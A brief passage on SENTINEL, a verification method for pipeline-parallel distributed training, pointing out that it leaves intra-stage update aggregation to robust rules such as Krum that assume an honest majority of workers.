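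SENTINEL checks only what passes between stages. Workers in the same stage also have to combine their updates, and a dishonest worker can interfere with that step without sending false activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave the combining to existing rules such as Krum, which also need an honest majority.
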